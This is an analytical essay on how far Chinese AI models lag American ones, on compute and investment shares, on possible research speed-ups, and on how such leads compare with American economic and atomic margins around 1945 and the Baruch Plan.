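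Epoch AI, a research institute, measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to late 2025 the lag averaged seven months. It was longest, at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024.

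Other estimates vary widely. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had reset the race overnight, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested three to five months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the gap was at least four months and probably six.

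| Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| From January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2 weeks to 6 months |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

*Sources, in order: Epoch AI; Epoch AI (2026); CAISI; Flanders-China and Mowshowitz; Raschka.*

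### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how the lag is calculated. The best score jumps when a company releases a better model, so by Raschka's method a tiny difference in score can change the lag by months. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January and its successor scores 110 in June. A Chinese model that scores 100 in July is six months behind, because an American model first reached 100 in January. One that scores 101 is one month behind, because no American model reached 101 before June. Epoch's method gives one month in both cases.

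The choice of tests matters more. On 23 October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index, on which Kimi scored 46 and Opus still scored 58. The gap grew from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed. About 60 per cent of the new index uses private questions or answers, which developers cannot train on. Kimi's lower score fits the common suspicion that Chinese models do better on public tests than in practice, but the new version also gave more weight to difficult coding and science, which may account for some of the change.

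A single set of tests cannot track the lead in AI over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each test is useful only for a particular era. Once the leader and the follower both get nearly everything right, an old test shows no gap, however far apart they are on harder work.

The lag also depends on the task. People comparing web pages made by different models preferred Kimi K3's to those of every American rival, but it solved about 39 per cent of the hardest research mathematics problems, while some American models solved nearly 90 per cent (The Decoder, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*). British and American government testers also found it well behind the newest models at breaking into computer systems (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The American lead would therefore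 look larger to a government worried about cyberattacks than to a company that wants cheap web design.

Percentages are the least useful way to state the gap between the best American and Chinese models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that this gap has almost completely closed, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the report's figure as 2.7 per cent. But in mid-November 2025 China was about seven months behind on Epoch's index, even though the best American score was only 3.5 per cent higher than the best Chinese one. That percentage depends on where Epoch chose to start the scale, because the index has no natural zero.

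A shorter lag does not always mean a smaller gap in ability, because the leaders may be improving faster. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind on Epoch's index, or about four months. At their pace between June 2024 and August 2025, the American leaders took about five and a half months to gain 8 points. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he writes that "the months are denser now".

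### How far apart are the companies?

The table gives the scores of the best model from each of four companies on the new Intelligence Index in late October 2026.

| Company | Model | Score | Behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 1 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 12 |

*Source: Artificial Analysis.*

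In November Anthropic raised the top score to 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Anthropic's release raised its score by 7 points, when it had previously led OpenAI by only one. At that rate, one American company leads the next by a few weeks to a few months, and the order can change with each release.

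Even this is uncertain, as Google's position shows. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the old version of the index, but Google was 7 points behind OpenAI on the new one. In July, when the index used even earlier tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z AI fewer than 10 points behind first place.

### Computing, chips and money

Compute, the computing capacity used to train and run models, is much less evenly divided than ability. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the capacity in their worldwide sample in March 2025, five times China's 15 per cent. Their sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have reason not to disclose theirs, so the true American share could be quite different. Several companies hold the American capacity,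 so no single company has a comparable share.

China also has trouble adding to its stock. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2025, and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire was arguing for export controls, but others describe the same shortage. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted in Egypt Independent, said Chinese developers "can't get the volume" from domestic chipmakers. Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations old, but Beijing had not yet cleared the imports.

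According to Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global, American private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in one year, out of total AI investment of $581.7 billion, so the American share was at least 49 per cent. Private investment leaves out government money, which is more important in China. The Chinese company Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion in three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That is about a sixteenth as much per year as American private investors put in.

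A large advantage in computing has so far produced a modest advantage in ability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, an American model of 2025, took about 120 times as much computing to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but Grok 4 scored only 2.4 points higher. The estimate for Grok is speculative. Still, following plainly takes less computing than leading. Kimi K2 Thinking also far outscored the original GPT-4 with a fifth of the training computing, because developers had learned in the meantime how to get more from each chip.

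### What public comparisons miss

All these lags compare models that the public can use. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. If each side keeps its models private for a while before releasing them, then:

*true lag = public lag + time the leader holds models back − time the rival holds them back*

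If American companies hold a model for five months before release and Chinese companies for one, a public lag of three months means a true lag of seven. The holding times are secret and probably vary between models. But the Axios report suggests that the top American companies are holding models for longer, because staff doubt that they can release the strongest ones safely. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI may be small even among unreleased models. In December 2026 the two companies jointly announced that unreleased models at each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

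Rivals also narrow the gap by *distillation*, in which they send a stronger model many thousands of questions and train their own model to produce similar answers and reasoning. This costs much less than discovering independently how to produce good answers.

People disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), cites an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. *On Kimi K3* also treats it as one of several factors, and notes that Kimi K3 was much larger than its predecessors. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's unevenness, since a model can copy only what was covered by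 the questions put to the original model.

If the American official is right, the Chinese lag depends partly on American policy. Outsiders cannot distil a model that a company has not released, so holding models back would lengthen the lead as well as hide it.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR, an independent evaluator that had access to Anthropic's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The models may also be improving more slowly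 on work that is harder to define and grade.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up of its own in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good result for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing and investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). An interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, though the company may have changed in those few weeks.

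Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, and would be considerably weaker if that estimate were wrong. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an explosion in AI ability before 2029 would take it past every human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

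### What a speed-up would do to a lead

A doubling of research speed could lengthen or shorten the American lead, depending on who gets it. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and both sides had been progressing at the same pace. The table shows their positions a year after the leader doubles its pace.

| Who doubles their pace | Months since the leader was where the rival is | Months the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
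|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Both, at once | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The leader, then the rival six months later | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| The leader only | 7.5 | 15 |

In the bottom row, the leader makes in one year what would have been 24 months of progress at the old pace, while the rival makes 12, so a gap of 3 months grows to 15. The rival, still at the old pace, needs 15 months to reach the leader's current level. But because the leader has been moving at double speed, it was at the rival's current level only 7.5 months ago.

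The published lags, like the middle column, measure how long ago the leader was at a rival's current level. Lead time, like the last column, is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal while everyone keeps the same pace, but if only the leader speeds up, the published lags will understate the lead time.

Progress might also accelerate by itself. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine what happens once AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software then amounts to more researchers, who improve the software further. The result depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a simple version of the model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before:

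- If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the last, so progress accelerates.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes equally long.
- If *r* is ½, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson think it quite possible that *r* is above 1. In a later Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 per cent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

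The main objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a quarter of a project's time goes on experiments that cannot run faster, infinitely fast researchers would speed it up only fourfold. Better software might reduce the computing each experiment needs, but researchers may have to test new ideas at large scale to know whether they work. No one has yet observed a laboratory where AI does all the research, so the data behind *r* come from human researchers whose computing power was also growing.

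### Would rivals catch up?

The shortage of chips in China is the strongest reason to expect a wider lead. Automated researchers run on chips, so a country with five times the computing power could run far more of them, even if both countries had the same model. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) reported in January that officials at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu saw only a slim chance of catching up and blamed export controls. One analyst suspected them of lobbying Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's chips. Kimi K3 appeared six months later, so their pessimism was at least premature. By late November, however, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) had again raised the possibility that Chinese models would lag by up to nine months, because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

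Lagging companies can narrow the gap because researchers change jobs and publish papers, and because a rival's product shows what is possible. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how Chinese developers also get round the chip shortage by smuggling chips and renting computers abroad.

A spy who stole a model's weights could erase the lead in a day. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to attack them. But the thief would still have fewer chips to run the model on, and the victim would keep its staff and any better model still in training. If the victim's research were very fast, the stolen model would soon be out of date, and the thief would have to steal again to keep up.

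Governments might also attack a leader rather than copy it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*. It would work only if other states noticed the danger in time, and software progress is much harder to see from outside than a building site. Bombing an American data centre would also risk war, so the threat might not be believable until the lead had become frightening.

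Finally, the country with the best models may not be the one that uses AI most. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, contrasts the American emphasis on enormous computing power with China's emphasis on open models and rapid use throughout its economy. A factory that adopts a three-month-old model this year will probably gain more than one that waits two years for the best. Rapid adoption matters less if the newest models can do things that older ones cannot do at all, such as designing a weapon or running a laboratory.

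### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in AI could eventually become a lead in everything else. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought asks whether a country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without conquering anyone. With steady growth, a head start alone would not be enough. If two economies both double every year and one is three months ahead, the leader always has about 1.2 times the other's output.

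Davidson's argument rests on growth that keeps getting faster, as robots and AI build more robots and AI. Suppose that the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, and that a second country follows the same path exactly three months later:

| Leader's output compared with the start | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times |
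| 8 times | 2 times |
| 16 times | 2.8 times |
| 32 times | 4.8 times |

The follower is never more than three months behind, but more and more growth happens in those three months, so the leader's share of their combined output approaches 100 per cent unless something interrupts the process.

Many things could stop the leader's advantage from growing. Growth must slow once it meets physical limits, and then the follower catches up. Factories, mines and power stations take longer to build than software takes to copy. Other countries own most of the world's land and minerals, and the most advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so these countries could refuse to sell or demand a large share of the gains. The leader might also choose to sell its technology, since customers would pay well for it. Davidson shows that a short lead could matter enormously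 under one kind of growth, but no modern economy has grown that way.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios below assume that the United States starts three months ahead with 75 per cent of the world's AI computing. The lead times assume that the nearest rival progresses at its own pace.

| | Lead time | Share of world AI computing | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 3 months | 50% | Rivals keep copying, any speed-up spreads quickly, and computing elsewhere grows three times as much as in the United States |
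| **Middling** | 15 months | 75% | American research runs at twice the rival's pace for a year, and each country's share of computing stays the same |
| **Extreme** | about 9 years | 95% | American AI makes ten years' progress in one while the rival's pace stays the same, and American computing grows six times as much as everyone else's |

In the extreme scenario, the United States might also come to produce most of the world's output, but only if factories and power stations could grow nearly as fast as the software improved. The nine-year lead is also the least stable of the three, because one theft or one rival with its own automated researchers could remove most of it.

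The small scenario is closest to the public record of 2026. The middle scenario requires METR's estimate to hold for American research in general and rivals to go without the same speed-up for a year, which is plausible if the best models stay private. The extreme scenario would require AI to take over research completely, progress to accelerate sharply despite limited chips, and all rivals to fail to copy, steal or sabotage the result in time.

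## How do the margins of 1945 compare with AI leads on the same scales?

The United States probably has a larger share of the world's AI computing today than it had of the world's output, gold or new lending in 1945. But its lead in time is much shorter, about three months for AI models compared with 49 months for the atomic bomb.

### The margins side by side

| | Share | Ratio to nearest rival | Lead time |
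|---|---|---|---|
| **The 1940s** | | | |
| World output, 1945 | 32–35% | 4.3 | about 28 years |
| Steel, 1947 | about 56% | over 4 | |
| Monetary gold, end of 1945 | 60% | 8 | |
| New loans, 1944–46 | about 60% | about 4 | |
| Major warships built, 1939–45 | 73% | nearly 8 | |
| Atomic bombs, 1945–49 | 100% | | 49 months |
| **AI** | | | |
| At present | 75% | 5 | 3 months |
| Small scenario | 50% | 1.7 | 3 months |
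| Middling scenario | 75% | 5 | 15 months |
| Extreme scenario | 95% | 30 | about 9 years |

*In the AI rows, shares and ratios are for computing and lead times are for models. The scenario ratios assume that China keeps three fifths of the computing outside the United States.*

The output ratio of 4.3 compares the United States with the Soviet Union, and Harrison's figures give 4.5 for Britain. On Maddison's estimates, Soviet output did not reach the American level of 1945 until about 1973. The lead times for gold and loans are blank because no other country was trying to catch up. Britain would have needed nearly nineteen years of the world's gold mine output to match the American gold stock.

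American AI computing today most resembles wartime shipbuilding when measured by share, but it is closer to output and lending when measured by ratio. None of the American leads from the 1940s in the table was as short as three months.

### Turning months into ratios

A lead in time can be converted into a ratio if we know how fast something is growing. If an input grows *k*-fold a year and the rival is *m* months behind on the same path, then:

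*ratio = k^(m/12)*

If growth is tenfold a year, a six-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 3.2. Actual growth is slower. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Lead | Ratio in training compute | Ratio in chips sold |
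|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 15 months | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 49 months | about 700 | about 42 |
| 9 years | about 2 million | about 3,800 |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year, so 15 months of growth could multiply it by anything from 5.7 to 9.4. The bottom row is only arithmetic, because growth could not continue at that pace for nine years. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $79 trillion in nine years, more than half of the world's present yearly output.

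The formula can also convert a ratio into months of growth in training compute. America's 4.3-fold lead over the Soviet Union in output equals about 11 months, and its eightfold lead over Britain in gold equals about 15 months. The middle AI scenario therefore gives a ratio similar to the American lead in gold.

A lead in inputs can overstate a lead in power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At fivefold growth a year, a tenfold lead would amount to 17 months. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a model released in June 2026 by Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier. Spending on computing also pays for serving customers, which explains some of the difference.

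The ratio of abilities depends on the task as well. UK AISI and CAISI compared Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the American models that were best at cyberattacks:

- In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the American models 28.5, a ratio of 1.7.
- Kimi completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The two best American models did so in six and seven, a ratio of 6 or 7.
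- On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi never gained full control of the target. The American models did so on 20 tasks on average, so there is no ratio to calculate.

The third result resembles the atomic monopoly, when the Soviet Union had no bombs. A government defending its networks would care more about that result than about the average number of steps.

### Forty-nine months then and now

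The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, about sixteen times as long as the present public lead in AI models, which is about three months. A rival three months behind is where American companies were this September, while a rival 49 months behind would be where they were in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Calendar time is a poor measure of a lead when the pace of change differs. In April 1947, 20 months into the monopoly, every American atomic bomb was still of the type used on Nagasaki, and the stockpile held no better weapon. AI models have improved much faster, and the pace has increased. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen 90 per cent faster since April 2024, so three months now bring as much progress as nearly six did before. If the pace had doubled again at all the leading companies, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic,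 three months would bring as much progress as eleven did before April 2024.

The value of a lead also depends on how much the leader can build and use before the rival catches up. If the atomic monopoly had lasted only 15 months, the United States would have had about nine bombs when it ended. Of the bombs it built during the monopoly, more than nine tenths came in 1948 and 1949. Because production was accelerating, the value of the lead grew much faster than its length.

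An AI company can put a better model to work sooner, by copying it onto chips that are already running. Within three months it could search a great deal of software for flaws. Adding capacity takes longer:

- If the stock of chips grows as fast as sales, it increases by about a quarter in three months and triples in 15.
- A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so a 15-month lead would be over before a centre started on its first day could open.
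- Davidson, of Forethought, guesses that once AI can do all human work, the stock of factories and machines might double every year. It would then grow by 19 per cent in three months, 2.4-fold in 15 months and about 500-fold in nine years.

Davidson also asks how fast a single company would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world. Suppose it bought $1 trillion of factories and robots and had nine months before rivals matched its AI. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company's capital would have to double every month, to $512 trillion. Davidson thinks this is unlikely soon after AI reaches human level, but somewhat more plausible after a burst of very fast software progress.

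### How long would it take to restore the economy of 1945?

The United States now produces about a quarter of the world's output at market exchange rates. FocusEconomics puts its 2026 GDP at $32.1 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world GDP at $126.3 trillion, which makes the American share 25.4 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which values output at common prices, world GDP is $222.8 trillion and the American share is only 14.4 per cent.

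China's output is also much closer to America's than any rival's was in 1945. According to Statistics Times (2026), which uses IMF data, American output exceeds China's by $11.2 trillion at exchange rates but falls short by $11.7 trillion at common prices. The ratio of American to Chinese output is about 1.5 at exchange rates and 0.7 at common prices.

To see how fast AI could restore the old share, let *s* be the American share of world output. Then *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) is American output divided by everyone else's. If the American economy grows at rate *g* and the rest of the world at rate *h*, this quotient, the *odds* of the share, grows at *g* − *h*. The time needed to reach a target share is:

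*years = (ln(target odds) − ln(present odds)) ÷ (g − h)*

| American growth above the rest of the world's, points a year | From 25% to 35%, exchange rates | From 25% to 50%, exchange rates | From 14% to a third, common prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 31 years | 72 years | 73 years |
| 2.8 | 16 years | 38 years | 39 years |
| 10 | 4.6 years | 10.8 years | 10.9 years |
| 30 | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 3.6 years |

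*Continuous growth, with constant relative prices and exchange rates.*

Each of the two right-hand columns uses the same method for today's share as for the 1945 share, and they give almost the same time. The United States produced about a third of the world's output in 1945 at common prices and perhaps half at exchange rates. Comparing today's 25 per cent, which is measured at exchange rates, with the third of 1945 is an easy mistake that cuts the time by more than half. The starting figure matters less, since starting from 26 per cent would only shorten the time to reach half at exchange rates from 10.8 years to 10.5.

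A growth gap of ten points a year is large but not unprecedented. Between 1938 and 1945, recovery from a slump and then a world war raised the American share of world output from about 20 to 32 per cent, which required American output to grow about nine points a year faster than the rest of the world's.

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth cover the whole range in the table. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year by Goldman Sachs economists and 2.8 by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports much higher figures from people close to the industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 per cent or more.

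These are forecasts of growth, not of a gap between countries. If AI raised growth by ten percentage points everywhere, the American share would not change. The table applies only if other countries get none of the extra growth. That assumption is hard to reconcile with a three-month lead in models that anyone can buy now or download soon.

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) uses an older comparison, considering whether AI could separate leading countries from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent cannot rise eightfold, but the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's can, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives roughly Davidson's figure. This would take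 about 21 years if the US economy grew ten percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, and about seven years if it grew 30 points faster.

### Would leads of these sizes obtain concessions?

New credit obtained the most for the United States in the 1940s. The country supplied about 60 per cent of it, about four times as much as the next lender. Borrowers also faced a long wait without it, which Keynes estimated at about five years for Britain.

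**The small scenario** falls short of these margins on every scale. Half of the world's computing is a smaller share than the United States had of new credit. A government that disliked American terms could wait three months or use a Chinese model, but it might still need American help with security. If the newest models can break into systems that older ones cannot, three months is a long time to go without warnings and repairs, and a government might make concessions to get that help early.

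**The middling scenario** matches the American position in credit by share and ratio, but its fifteen-month lead is shorter. That is less than a third as long as the atomic monopoly lasted and a quarter of the time Keynes thought Britain would need. Rivals would want access to the best models and the chips to run their own. Countries without strong AI companies would probably need this access more than China would, much as Britain needed dollars more than the Soviet Union did.

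The American share would also be harder to use as leverage if several companies held it. Davidson gives the example of American AI directing workers in German factories. A single American supplier could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several suppliers competed, the factory owners might take most of them. In 1945 most new credit came from the US government. To bargain in the same way with AI, it would have to control what American companies sold abroad.

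In **the extreme scenario**, the AI lead is larger than the American leads of 1945 in output, gold and credit, by both share and ratio, and its lead time of nine years is more than twice the length of the atomic monopoly. Rivals might need the leader's AI for medicine, defence and much of their industry, and waiting nine years would be a very poor alternative. On size alone, the leader could obtain more with such a lead than the United States did with credit.

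But the leader would also depend on other countries, particularly for advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If the United States already produced more than half of the world's output, it would still do so afterwards, and its ability to survive without trade would help it bargain for better terms.

Davidson's threshold of half comes from a model in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and the other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be three times as large and would grow three times as fast. A country could outgrow the others only if it began with more than half of world output. At common prices the United States was well below half even in 1945, though Davidson notes that the United States and its allies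 together are above it today.

He thinks the main obstacle is that other countries would copy the leader's technology, and that stopping them would take a large and well-coordinated effort. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disagrees. The reader argues that once AI systems do the research, no human staff will know the secrets, so spying will become much harder. Even a small nation might then outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as others did not attack it or cut off its trade. A laboratory without human staff would have no one like Klaus Fuchs to leak its secrets, but someone could still steal the model itself.

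### The Baruch Plan as a precedent for AI

Writers on AI who look back to the 1940s have focused mostly on the attempt to control the bomb, and less on the size of the US lead. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing powerful technologies. They find that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but warn that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

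The vote on the Baruch Plan fits that warning, because ten governments approved it while the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about who should take the first risk.

BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* identifies two conditions under which governments take radical proposals seriously: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs. It also points out that atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before the talks began, whereas AI might cause no comparable disaster before governments have to decide what to do about it.

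Others draw more specific conclusions from the plan's failure. In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI blames countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and wants AI agreements designed to make giving it up easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single body with a monopoly over a dangerous technology. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than Baruch had proposed. Galilei acknowledges not knowing which lessons matter most for AI, and one failed negotiation cannot settle that question.

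The length of the lead also affects whether such a negotiation is possible. The commission voted on Baruch's plan six and a half months after he presented it, before anyone had set up an inspectorate or moved any uranium. The Americans could wait because they expected their monopoly to last for years. The public American lead in AI is currently shorter than six and a half months, so it would have run out before the vote.
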